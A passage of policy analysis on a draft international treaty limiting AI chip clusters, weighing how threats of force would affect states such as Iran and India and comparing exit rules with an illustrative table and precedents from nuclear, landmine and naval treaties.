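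The threat of force is more likely to confirm the fears of states that already distrust the United States or China. Iran was a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty when its enemies bombed it, and the draft would allow attacks on members as well as outsiders. A government could reasonably conclude that joining would expose its data centers without protecting them.

India would be a hard case. It refused the nuclear treaty because China could keep weapons that India could not have, and this agreement would give China a veto that India lacked. India has nuclear weapons, so a threat to bomb its data centers would not be very believable. It needs foreign chips, but withholding them would support its complaint that the rules favor the powers already ahead.

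A promise not to attack members that passed inspection would help, especially if the panel deciding which members had passed was controlled by neither the United States nor China. The draft gives an accused state five days to explain itself, but leaves the decision to the council.

### Leaving the agreement

The exit rule affects how much a state risks by joining. Suppose a state gains 3 units of benefit a year from membership. Each year there is a 10 percent chance that a rival starts to threaten it, and from then on the limit does it 20 units of harm a year until it can leave.

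| Exit rule | Loss if the threat appears | Expected loss per year | Does the state join? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four months' notice | 6.7 | 0.7 | Yes |
| Exit only at a renewal every two years (average wait of one year) | 20 | 2 | Yes |
| Twelve months' notice and surrender of chips worth 15 | 35 | 3.5 | No |
| No exit until a three-year war ends | 60 | 6 | No |

The numbers are invented, but they show why a threatened state would prefer an easy exit. Its rival, however, could leave just as easily and restart with more chips, so a lagging state would want the leader's exit to be slow.

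The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft requires departing states to surrender their chips, as in the third row. A state that left would have to hand over or destroy all its large chip clusters under supervision, and members could still attack it afterward if it tried to build superintelligence. This makes a sudden breakout harder. But it is hard to imagine anyone forcing the United States to give up its data centers, so in practice the rule would mainly bind weaker states.

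A ban on leaving during a war would resemble Article 20 of the landmine treaty, which encouraged Russia's neighbors to leave before a war began. The ban would do less harm in an AI agreement that also bound the attacker. Even then, inspectors would probably go home once the fighting started, and the victim could no longer check whether its enemy was complying. States near a likely aggressor would still have reason to stay out of the agreement, or to leave at the first sign of danger.

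Scheduled renewal gives a lagging state a regular chance to ask for better terms, as non-nuclear states did in 1995 before agreeing to make the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty permanent. In Gan's main example, a term of about 18 months would end just before monitoring stopped being worthwhile. But short terms mean frequent bargaining, and both sides might stockpile chips as each deadline approached.

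The 1930 naval treaty had a narrower escape clause. If a navy outside the agreement grew enough to threaten a member, that member could exceed its own limits after telling the others by how much. A similar clause would let a threatened state respond to an outsider's AI program without ending the whole agreement. It wouldn't help against a rival inside the agreement, so a lagging state might also ask for a shorter notice period than the leader's, such as four months instead of twelve. The United States would probably object, because China could then spend eight months free of the limits while the United States was still bound by them.
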